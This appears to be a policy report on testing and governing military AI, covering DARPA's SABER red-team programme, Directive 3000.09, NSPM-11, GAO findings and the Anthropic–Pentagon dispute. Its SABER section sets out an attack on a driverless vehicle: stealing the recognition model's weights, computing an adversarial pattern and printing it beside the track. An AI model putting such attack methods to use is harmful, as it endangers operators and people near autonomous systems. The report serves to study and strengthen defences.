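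Field conditions could make the danger smaller or larger than laboratory results suggest. The RAND-led team's patches, for instance, failed once they were printed. But an enemy could also attack in other ways. Nathaniel Bastian, the Army lieutenant colonel who manages SABER, said in SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that earlier work had been "overly focused on the model". He wants red teams to also consider everything around the model, including the sensors, the data links, and the computers on which developers retrain it.

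The call for proposals, DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), allows red teams to combine physical objects, computed patterns, hacking and electronic warfare. An attack on a driverless vehicle might go as follows:

1. The red team breaks into a database or computer and copies the weights of the vehicle's recognition model.
2. It uses the weights to compute a pattern that the model will mistake for an obstacle.
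3. It prints the pattern on material that resists glare and places it beside the track.
4. The vehicle detects an obstacle that isn't there and slows down.

This attack would be in scope for DARPA because it works by causing an AI error. Hacking the steering without attacking the AI would be out of scope, even if the result were the same for the vehicle's owner. DARPA draws the line there because the military has an established process for testing ordinary cybersecurity but none for attacks that cause AI errors.

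#### The exercises

Contractors build the attack tools, and one contractor combines them into a single kit. Other research teams, called blue teams, bring vehicles they have already developed. A government team plans the exercises, carries out the attacks and measures the results.

| | Ground exercise | Drone exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle's task | Drive over rough terrain to a goal | Complete a reconnaissance or strike mission |
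| Likely sensors | Optical, thermal, satellite navigation, lidar, radar | Optical, possibly thermal |
| Red team's aim | Reduce average speed | Reduce the share of missions that succeed |
| Planned place | Seattle area | West Point, New York |
| Programme months | 5 to 13 | 14 to 22 |

The drones are helicopter-like craft that can keep working when jamming cuts them off from their operator. DARPA has been less specific about the ground vehicle. In DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), a bidder assumes that the vehicle comes from RACER, the agency's off-road driving programme, and the agency neither confirms nor corrects this. DARPA has since finished RACER's eighth and last experiment, at Fort Irwin in California.

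Each exercise consists of four experiments of about a week each, in its first, third, sixth and ninth months. In the first experiment the red team uses only existing tools, which provides a baseline. It can then study what failed and improve its attacks for the later experiments, so SABER's design includes the adaptation that GARD restricted.

The red team starts without passwords, planted backdoors or copies of the model. But DARPA also told bidders that the exercises would use four levels of access: white-box, grey-box (partial knowledge), black-box and hidden-box (no access to the model). Both statements can be true if the red team has to break in to gain knowledge in some runs and the organisers provide it in others.

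One of SABER's most useful results could be a comparison of attacks made with different levels of access to the model. Suppose a printed pattern slows the vehicle by half when the red team has the model's weights and by 5% when it doesn't. The cheapest defence would then be to keep the weights secret, for instance by making the vehicle erase them if it is captured. If the two figures were similar, secrecy would achieve little and the developers would have to change the model or its sensors.

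### One score for damage, time and cost

DARPA scores the red team with a formula it calls AI Red Team Effectiveness:

score = 1 / (θP × P + θT × T + θC × C)

P is the vehicle's performance under attack divided by its performance without one. T and C are the time and money the attack takes, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The θ values are weights that add up to one and reflect how much each factor matters in that exercise. A stronger, faster or cheaper attack shrinks the denominator and so raises the score. The targets are increases of 10%, 20% and 40% over the baseline in the second, third and fourth experiments.

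An invented case shows what such an increase can mean. Suppose the weights are 0.5 for performance and 0.25 each for time and cost. In the baseline experiment, the red team slows a vehicle from 20 to 16 km/h, so P is 0.8, and T and C are both 0.6. The score is

1 / (0.40 + 0.15 + 0.15) ≈ 1.43

A 40% increase brings it to 2.0. The red team could get there by slowing the vehicle to 8 km/h without changing the attack's cost or preparation time. Or it could leave the vehicle at 16 km/h and cut T and C from 0.6 to 0.2, which would make the attack feasible for an enemy with less money and time. Both results matter to the vehicle's owner, who would respond to them differently, so DARPA should report the three parts separately.

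The programme manager's slides, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (Bastian, 2025), define P for the drones as the mission failure rate under attack divided by the success rate without one. If drones normally succeed on 80% of missions, an attack that makes 40% fail gives a P of 0.5, and one that makes 80% fail gives a P of 1. The stronger attack therefore gets the lower score. The call for proposals avoids this mistake by using the same performance measure, such as the success rate, in both halves of the ratio. The slides also describe the inverse of the score as a stand-in for risk, although that inverse falls as attacks become more effective.

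The smaller increases could be hard to detect with few test runs. Suppose a drone succeeds on 16 of 20 missions without an attack and 10 of 20 with one. The difference is 30 percentage points, but the margin of error at 95% confidence is about 28 points. DARPA's targets don't include a minimum number of runs, and there may not be time for many in a week of field testing. An apparent gain of 10% between two experiments could easily be due to luck or a change in the weather.

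The score also measures the red team's performance, not the vehicle's. It rises when the attackers improve, and it would fall if the vehicle's developers fixed a weakness between experiments. A programme manager deciding whether to field the vehicle needs the speed or success rate at each level of access, and the number of runs.

### Contractors and results so far

DARPA told bidders to expect a start in early November 2025, but the first contracts began on 1 February 2026. HigherGov's *HR001126CE029* (2026) lists Lockheed Martin's contract at $4.7 million, with an end date of 31 January 2028 and 51 bids. BAE Systems won a $3.9 million contract, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Lockheed Martin, BAE to defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026). In May, Kitware (2026) announced a third contract, worth $4 million, under which it leads work with Scientific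 Systems Company on physical-world attacks. The three contracts total about $12.6 million.

DARPA reimburses BAE's costs instead of paying a fixed price. The award notice, SAM Daily's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2026), attributes this to uncertainties in the research that make the costs too hard to estimate. A buyer can hold a supplier to a price and a threshold when both know roughly what is achievable, but neither DARPA nor BAE knows that here.

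If February 2026 was the programme's first month, the ground exercise runs from June 2026 to February 2027 and the drone exercise from March to November 2027. Three of the four ground experiments should then have taken place by the end of November 2026. DARPA has not published results from any of them, and it may never publish the important ones, because participants need a secret clearance and contractors need the agency's approval to publish anything. No public evidence therefore contradicts SABER's premise that nobody has shown these attacks working in operations, though people inside the programme may already have such evidence.

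### When the measure is the research problem

GARD and SABER both start from measurable quantities, such as correct labels or kilometres per hour. DARPA had no such quantity for ASIMOV (Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values), a programme it announced in 2024 to measure whether autonomous systems can follow military ethical norms. Its researchers are trying to create benchmarks for how ethically difficult a situation is and how ready a system is to act in it. They don't build weapons or the software that controls them. Seven organisations, including Lockheed Martin, Kitware and the University of New South Wales, won contracts. They generate many versions of a simulated scenario and vary the difficulty.

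A drone may be following a truck full of armed men that is alone on an empty road, passing a school, or carrying a child in the front seat. Most people would agree on how to rank these cases by difficulty, but a benchmark also needs a measure of how much harder each one is and a correct decision for each.

Asking experts is the obvious way to find out. Suppose ten officers consider the last version, and six would strike while four would not. The chance that two of them, picked at random, agree with each other is

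(6 × 5 + 4 × 3) / (10 × 9) ≈ 47%

If the benchmark treats the majority's view as correct, a drone can get full marks for a strike that four in ten officers consider wrong, and none for holding its fire, the choice those four favor. The researchers could use the disagreement as a measure of difficulty, which anyone can calculate. But ten officers with the same training may agree on a hard case because they all overlook the same thing.

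Some norms, such as the ban on attacking someone who is surrendering, are clearer, so a test can have a right answer. A low score could still mean either that the drone's rules were bad or that its recogniser missed the surrender. Testers could tell which by running each scenario twice, once with raw sensor data and once with the facts supplied. If the drone holds its fire only in the second run, its developers need to work on the recogniser.

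DARPA used the Department's 2022 plan for responsible AI to guide its benchmarks. The January 2026 strategy leaves out ethics, so it is unclear which office would require a system to pass the benchmarks.

### Research programmes outside the United States

European funders sometimes separate testing from research more fully by funding the test as a separate project. In several calls under the European Defence Fund, which finances joint military research for the European Union, one consortium organises a "technological challenge" and others compete in it. The Fund used this format for language technology in 2022 and for detecting hidden threats, such as mines and roadside bombs, in 2023. The organisers prepare difficult data and score all the teams in the same way, which makes the scores comparable, but no opponent studies the best entry and then tries to defeat it.

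Other allied documents state aims without thresholds. NATO's revised AI strategy of 2024 calls for an alliance-wide network for testing and evaluating AI, but gives no figure for how well a system should resist attack. In November 2024 Britain announced a Laboratory for AI Security Research, with £8.22 million of initial government money and the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory as one of its partners. Its announced purpose is to understand and counter threats to AI, and includes no target like GARD's recovery of 0.95.

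US funders have published more numerical targets, which lets outsiders check them. Some of GARD's targets are impossible to meet on well-known datasets, and a laboratory without a fixed target can switch to studying a new kind of attack when one appears. But if a funder never sets a threshold, nobody can later establish that the research fell short.

### Who tests, who may adapt and who must act

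The table compares the designs on three points that affect how much a buyer can rely on the results.

| Programme | Evaluator | Can attackers adapt? | Must anyone use the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GARD | Government evaluator, with a platform from a team barred from the defence work | Partly, within published attacks | No |
| SABER | Government team that also carries out the attacks | Yes, between experiments | No |
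| European challenges | Separate consortium | No | No |

GARD separated the people who built defences from those who tested them more clearly than SABER does. IARPA's TrojAI and DARPA's AIQ also keep the two groups apart. SABER's government team is independent of the vehicles' developers, but it has an unusual conflict of interest because it plans, carries out and evaluates the attacks. DARPA acknowledges that the effectiveness score mainly measures this team's performance. An outside group could record the vehicles' speeds and mission results and calculate the scores at little extra cost.

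SABER is clearly better than GARD on adaptation, because a red team with nine months and several attempts is much closer to a real enemy. But GARD's restriction made scores comparable, because every team faced the same attacks. A funder could get both advantages by running a fixed set of attacks to compare entries and then giving a skilled team time to break the best ones.

None of the programmes requires anyone to act on its findings. DARPA told bidders that SABER "is not interested in defense", though the red team will share its findings with the vehicles' developers. The agency hopes to pass the tools to the operational test office, Cyber Command and the Army's simulation and training office. These are sensible recipients because they already test systems or attack networks, but none has to use the tools on a particular vehicle by a particular date.

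Before the exercise starts, a programme office that plans to buy one of these vehicles could itself commit to acting on the result. For example, if a printed pattern costing less than $1,000 halved the vehicle's speed, the developer would have to fix the weakness and face the same red team again, or a named official would have to accept the risk in writing. The military's safety standard already requires this written acceptance for a faulty brake.

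## Who decides that a system is safe enough

Under the military's safety standard, the higher engineers rate a risk, the more senior the official who must accept it. For weapons that choose their own targets, the Pentagon adds a review by some of its most senior officials. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced the 2012 version, sets the rules for that review.

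### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The directive classifies weapons by what the operator does, however advanced the software is. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains the categories. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and attack targets without further help from an operator. It is operator-supervised if an operator watches it and can stop it. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the targets, or groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A missile that steers itself towards a ship an operator has chosen is therefore semi-autonomous.

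American policy doesn't ban any of these weapons, but they must all let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The government has described "appropriate" as a flexible term. A commander can exercise that judgement by deciding where, when and why to launch a weapon, without controlling each shot.

The table shows how the main technical rules would apply to a drone that hunts missile launchers.

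| Subject | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic testing | The weapon must work as expected against an enemy who adapts and uses practicable countermeasures | Testers use decoys and smoke, and change them after each flight |
| Limits on an attack | It must finish within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or ask the operator | The drone breaks off at the edge of its search area |
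| Lost communications | A semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed vehicle must not start choosing its own targets | Under jamming, the drone may attack the launcher its operator selected, but not another one it finds |
| Tampering | Safety features, anti-tamper devices and cybersecurity must match the harm that a failure or an intruder could cause | The drone rejects orders from a stolen radio |
| Changes | Testers must test the weapon again if its operation changes, for instance through machine learning | A retrained recogniser goes back to the range |

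These requirements are better than the 2018 aims because most describe behaviour that testers can observe. But the directive sets no failure rates. It requires a weapon to be robust enough to "minimize the probability and consequences of failures", so someone has to decide when the probability is low enough.

A weapon needs the approval of three officials before formal development begins and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both decisions. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering before development, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment before fielding. The director of operational testing is represented on a working group that advises these officials, but has no vote.

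#### Exemptions and waivers

Semi-autonomous weapons don't need the senior review. Operator-supervised weapons are also exempt if they defend a crewed base, ship or vehicle against fast or massed attacks and fire only at objects, such as incoming missiles. This exemption makes sense because a crew may have only seconds to respond. But Patriot, whose batteries killed three allied airmen in 2003, would probably qualify for it. The 2023 version also exempts supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles in the field.

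The directive doesn't apply to cyber weapons, mines or systems that are not weapons. It therefore appears not to cover software that proposes targets to a person, as Maven did in the Iran campaign, or a language model that drafts a strike plan.

The deputy secretary of defence may waive the senior review, but not the legal review, in cases of "urgent military need". Breaking Defense notes that the waiver can cover either stage or both. The defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026 requires the Department to notify Congress of any waiver under the directive. Until the end of 2029, an earlier act also requires an annual report to the defence committees on the lethal autonomous weapons the United States has approved and deployed.

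Outsiders know little about how the review works in practice. According to Human Rights Watch (2023), no weapon was known to have gone through it by 2019. Senior officials have not publicly confirmed whether the United States has developed a lethal autonomous weapon. If no weapon has gone through the review, developers may have kept a person in charge of target selection to avoid it, or few of them may have wanted to build such weapons.

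### The update due in September 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed NSPM-11, a memorandum on AI in national security. It required the Secretary to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September, and required annual reviews after that. No new version appears to have become public by early December. An unpublished version may exist, because the law requires the Secretary to inform the defence committees of any change within 30 days but doesn't require publication. Until a new text appears, the 2023 version remains the best public guide to the rules.

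Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) interprets the memorandum as a shift from putting governance first to putting speed of adoption first. The memorandum blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy", but it also requires all AI in national security to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and orders agencies to prioritise research into those properties.

The memorandum's definitions would need more work before a tester could use them. It defines reliability as the ability of a system "to perform as required, without failure, under given conditions". Without a probability and a length of time, a drone that has worked once could count as reliable. Robustness means maintaining a level of performance in varied circumstances, including ones outside the intended operating conditions. This is demanding because nobody can list all such circumstances, but the memorandum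 doesn't specify the level of performance. It gave defence and intelligence officials 120 days to submit standard testing methods to the White House, and those methods could supply the missing numbers. The White House reviews the methods before any publication.

Officials and critics disagree about how much human control the current directive guarantees. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a defence official says that under Directive 3000.09 a human operator "has always been in the loop". CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, published before the 2023 revision, pointed out that the phrase "human in the loop" did not appear in the Department's policy and that the directive did not require one. The Congressional Research Service reads the 2023 text the same way. The official may have been describing current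 practice, which can change without any change to the directive.

Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth in June to ask what the Department was considering. He feared it would change policy too quickly to think about the consequences. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the 2023 revision as a Pentagon official, was less worried because he trusted the military to prioritise reliability in its own weapons. Soldiers have a strong interest in weapons that work, but a weaker interest in avoiding errors that harm only distant civilians, which are also harder for them to notice.

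### Waiving rules and fielding models in 30 days

Hegseth's January 2026 strategy created a board that can waive non-statutory requirements, which are rules set by the Department rather than by Congress. The strategy called for removing obstacles in several areas, including testing and certification. It also set a target of fielding the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release, and made a supplier's ability to keep that pace a main criterion for buying its models.

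Much of the assurance system rests on Department documents rather than statute, including the safety standard with its risk matrix, the 2024 manual on testing AI and Directive 3000.09. The board can't waive the duties that Congress has written into law, which include operational tests of major weapons before full production and the new framework for assessing AI models. It is unclear whether the board could waive the senior review of an autonomous weapon, since the directive gives that power to the deputy secretary.

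The law on notifying Congress of waivers covers those issued under Directive 3000.09. It would not appear to require notice if the board excused a targeting assistant from part of the AI test manual.

Careful testing is possible within a 30-day target if there are enough testers. Suppose an expert needs 20 minutes to judge one answer from a planning assistant and works 160 hours a month. By the rule of three, ruling out an error rate above 1% takes about 300 answers without an error, or 100 hours of work, which one expert could finish in time. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 1,000 takes 1,000 hours, or about six experts, and ruling out a rate above 1 in 10,000 takes more than 60 experts. The target is reasonable for a tool that drafts memos, but for one that proposes strikes, the Department would need many more qualified testers, ready to start on the day of release.

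### A smaller test office

The Department has instead cut the office best placed to organise them. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, to shrink from 94 people to 46: 30 civilians, 15 military officers and one senior leader. He also ended its contractor support. He argued that the office had taken on redundant work that the law did not require and that slowed weapons delivery, and he expected the cuts to save more than $300 million a year.

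Some of that work may well have duplicated what the services' own testers do, but those testers belong to the services that want the weapons, while the director reports to the Secretary and to Congress. GAO found in 2026 that the staff losses reduced the office's capacity for oversight. The Pentagon's latest budget request would cut the office's funds by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

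Fewer than 46 people may work there now, because 46 is a ceiling and posts can stay empty, as they have in the division that oversees responsible AI.

### What GAO found in ten projects

On 14 October 2026 GAO published a review of how the Department applies its responsible-AI policy, which is meant to make AI safe and trustworthy. GAO surveyed ten parts of the Department, including the armed services and several agencies, and asked each about one AI project. The projects included automatic target recognition and agentic AI.

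EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that four officials said none of their project's requirements matched the policy's tenets. One of the six tenets is that requirements should address the risks of AI as well as the operational need. Seven officials said someone would continuously monitor the system's outputs after fielding, and three didn't know. Four said their offices had not identified the operational risks.

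These answers don't show that the four projects were unsafe, since a recogniser could have strict limits on false alarms that nobody had linked to the policy. The three "don't know" answers are more worrying, because monitoring needs staff, data links and a budget, and the people running a project would normally know if they had arranged them.

GAO did not choose the ten projects at random and warned against generalising from them. Even with a random sample, four out of ten would be compatible with a true share of about 12% to 74%. The Department had counted 378 AI projects by February 2026 and thought the real number was probably higher. The survey took place between June and August 2025, before the new strategy, so it can't show whether the push for speed has changed anything.

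The findings on staff are firmer because they cover the whole office. The responsible-AI division had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026 and was unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganisation. In April, 29 of the 64 tasks in the 2022 plan for responsible AI were unfinished. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) reports that the ten posts were meant to include an AI ethicist, and that the council coordinating the policy did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Air Force officials said in the survey that companies' proprietary models lacked transparency. The Marine Corps could not use the policy's assessment tools on classified systems, where many of the riskiest projects would run.

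GAO recommended that the Department give the council a charter and address the division's staffing. The Department agreed to both recommendations but had not completed either by late October.

### Speed or more assurance

People who favour speed argue that delay also endangers soldiers. If driverless trucks would keep soldiers out of ambushes, each extra month of testing keeps drivers at risk. They also argue that no test range reproduces a war, so the forces will find the most important faults only by using a system. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, told NOTUS that a policy on AI could be out of date in six months, and that the United States had to be able to respond to whatever its adversaries brought into battle. Hegseth's strategy likewise treats moving too slowly as the greater risk.

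Those who want more assurance reply that troops and civilians suffer when a system has a fault that testers could have found. They also dispute that assurance slows adoption. The Department's own 2022 plan argued that soldiers hesitate to use systems they don't trust, so rigorous testing speeds adoption in the end. A soldier who has seen a drone attack the wrong vehicle may switch off the next model, even if it is better.

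Both sides count lives, so a simple comparison shows where they differ:

lives lost by waiting = lives the system would save each month × months of delay

lives saved by testing = chance of a serious fault × share of such faults that testing would find × deaths the fault would cause before users stopped it

Suppose the trucks would save one driver's life a month and testers want six more months. Waiting would mean six more deaths. Suppose also that the chance of a serious fault is 30%, that testing would find half of such faults, and that a missed fault would kill 20 people before anyone stopped it. Testing would then save three lives on average (0.3 × 0.5 × 20), fewer than the six lost by waiting, so the army should field the trucks now. If a missed fault would kill 60 people, testing would save nine, and the army should wait. These figures are invented, and the comparison leaves out lost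 trust and any advantage to the enemy.

The last factor, the number of deaths before users stop the fault, probably varies most between systems. Soldiers notice quickly when a truck hits someone, but they may never learn that a strike hit the wrong vehicle. The argument that use reveals faults is therefore strong for supply trucks but weak for targeting software unless someone independently checks the results of strikes. The argument also depends on monitoring, which three of GAO's ten officials couldn't confirm.

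A commander can reduce the harm from a hidden fault without waiting for more tests by fielding ten trucks instead of a thousand, on one route, with people ready to stop them. This puts the system into real use, as advocates of speed want, while limiting the damage that concerns advocates of assurance. This approach works less well for a language model on a shared portal, because the model can reach every user on the first day.

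The Department could estimate most of the missing numbers from its own records. It could compare systems it fielded under urgent procedures with those that went through full testing, and count how many serious faults appeared in each group, how long they lasted and whom they harmed. It would have to account for urgent systems being sent to more dangerous places. The case for speed would be much stronger if faults were no more common in the urgent group, while the case for assurance would be much stronger if extra testing usually found faults that users had missed for months.

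### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In early 2026 the question of who decides became a legal dispute. Anthropic's model Claude was already running on classified networks, under a contract that banned its use for "lethal autonomous warfare" and for mass surveillance of Americans. In January Hegseth ordered the Department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports, citing the court's opinion, that he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and demanded that the company accept that language within three days. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

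Amodei's public statement that day treated autonomous weapons mainly as a matter of reliability. He accepted that fully autonomous weapons might one day be critical to national defence, but argued that the best current models were not reliable enough to run them and that supplying one for this use would endanger American troops and civilians. He added that Anthropic had offered to work with the Department on research to make such systems more reliable, and that the Department had not accepted.

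Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell replied that the Department did not want to use AI for autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. It wanted to use the model for all lawful purposes, and it would not let a company dictate how it made operational decisions. The Department believed a supplier's restrictions could endanger an operation and the troops in it.

On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude posed a significant supply-chain risk, and three days later the Department's chief information officer ordered it removed within 180 days.

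#### What the dispute was about

The two sides were closer on weapons than they seemed from their quarrel. Directive 3000.09 would have required any autonomous weapon built around Claude to pass realistic tests and a senior review before it was fielded. If Amodei was right about reliability, an honestly conducted test should have kept such a weapon out of service. The two sides disagreed about whether a supplier should be able to rule out that use in advance.

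The developer has a case for deciding whether a system is safe enough, because it has studied its model's failures more than anyone else has and the Department's AI test manual doesn't cover generative models. Military officials can reply that they, unlike a company, are accountable to elected leaders, and that a developer can't judge a weapon it hasn't seen. For example, a weapon that uses a language model may be safe enough if a simpler component keeps the model within strict limits, even if the model alone isn't.

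Neither side's statement included a failure rate. A useful test would put a current model in control of a weapon's target selection in a realistic simulation, with decoys, civilians and an adaptive red team, and compare its errors with those of trained operators doing the same task. The result would apply only to that model and that weapon.

Definitions were also part of the problem. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argues that the push to put AI into weapons has exposed disagreement over what an autonomous weapon is, and that the directive's definitions need updating rather than replacing. An officer who hastily approves a model's list of targets has formally selected them, but a supplier might still regard that as autonomous warfare.

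#### The courts

On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the Department's decision by two votes to one. The majority found "ample support" for the conclusion that keeping Claude in the Department's systems posed a national-security risk covered by a 2018 procurement law. The court ruled on the Department's power to exclude a supplier and did not decide whether language models are reliable enough to control weapons.

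Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and conflicts with a California court's decision on a parallel designation (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The full court had apparently not ruled on the request by 20 November, when Morse wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that it would probably agree to a rehearing.

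NSPM-11 has made the Department's position general policy. Agencies must ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can disable or degrade an AI system that troops depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. They must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, subject to limited waivers. The rule on changes could help testers know when to repeat their tests, but it could delay an urgent security fix if approval is slow.

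### Britain, NATO and China

The British Ministry of Defence's JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), covers more kinds of system than Directive 3000.09 does. It applies to AI throughout British defence, including software that only gives advice. Each main defence organisation must appoint a senior officer responsible for its use of AI. Project teams must assess ethical risks from planning to disposal, and riskier projects need approval from more senior people. A British equivalent of Maven would therefore need an ethical risk assessment, although nobody would classify it as a weapon.

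One of the ministry's five ethical principles is that AI systems must be demonstrably reliable, robust and secure. The word "demonstrably" puts the burden of proof on the developer. But JSP 936, like the American directive, sets no general failure rate. A single figure would make little sense for both a payroll tool and a missile, so each project has to choose its own. The quality of the system then depends on whether the approving official challenges that choice.

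NATO adopted six principles of responsible use in 2021: lawfulness, responsibility, explainability, reliability, governability and bias mitigation. Under the reliability principle, members should define explicit uses for each application and test its safety, security and robustness within those uses throughout its life. Governability includes being able to disengage or switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. Members do most of the testing and certification themselves, so the principles give them shared terms more than a shared standard, and a drone that one ally has certified may still fail another's tests.

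Chinese military writers describe many of the same difficulties. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), by Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, reviews dozens of Chinese-language journal articles by defence experts. These experts doubted that current AI was trustworthy enough for combat. They worried about models whose reasoning nobody can inspect, weak testing standards, vulnerable networks and a shortage of realistic data from an army that has not fought a major war since 1979.

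If China's forces can't rely on their AI either, as these articles suggest, the argument for speed is weaker, because the United States loses less by spending some extra months on tests. But the articles are not official policy, they predate the current models, and experts who want research money have a reason to stress shortcomings. China was not among the 58 states that had endorsed an American-led declaration on responsible military AI by November 2024.

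### Bills before Congress

Several members of Congress want to turn parts of Directive 3000.09 into law. The proposal furthest along is in the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2027, which the committee finished on 10 June 2026. The relevant provisions largely follow a bill by two Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, which the Republican majority accepted as part of its base text. The full Senate had not yet taken up the draft when NOTUS reported on it later that month. To become law, the provisions would need approval from the Senate, the House and the president.

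According to the Arms Control Association, the draft would keep the senior review and make it a legal requirement, so the board created by Hegseth's strategy could no longer waive it as a Department rule. The draft would also require that weapons allow human supervision, give operators a way to intervene or stop an attack, and record how they select targets. It would ban AI from any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but it leaves out a ban on using AI to choose nuclear targets, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in a separate bill.

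The rules on supervision would be hard to apply to a drone built to fight under jamming, because nobody can supervise or stop it once it loses its link. Lawmakers could interpret the rules as a ban on such drones, or accept limits that the operator sets before launch, such as a search area and a time after which the drone must break off. The choice would matter a great deal to armed forces, since operating without a link is one of the main reasons to make a weapon autonomous.

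The draft would also set up a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. This provision may do the most to settle the argument over speed, because it would supply the fault counts that both sides lack. Near misses are much more common than deaths, so they would reveal a rising risk sooner. The repository would work only if units reported honestly, which they are more likely to do if a report can't end an officer's career.

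The operational test office would have to ensure that the weapons work against adaptive enemies. The office would take on this duty with about half its former staff unless Congress also restores its funds.

Both the committee and the Pentagon want a new command for autonomous systems. Hegseth announced his version, Autonomous Warfare Command, on 30 September. According to a 30 November memorandum that Vincent obtained, the command is to begin operating by October 2027, and officials are to discuss its buying powers with Congress by the end of 2026. If Congress doesn't legislate, officials expect the Secretary to delegate powers he already has. The approved mission calls for cheap uncrewed systems that the forces can build quickly and in large numbers, and doesn't mention reliability.

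The command's buying powers matter for safety because both the buyer and the users must sign to accept a Serious or High risk. If the new command both buys and operates its drones, the two signatories could answer to the same commander. Congress could prevent this by requiring one signature to come from outside the command.
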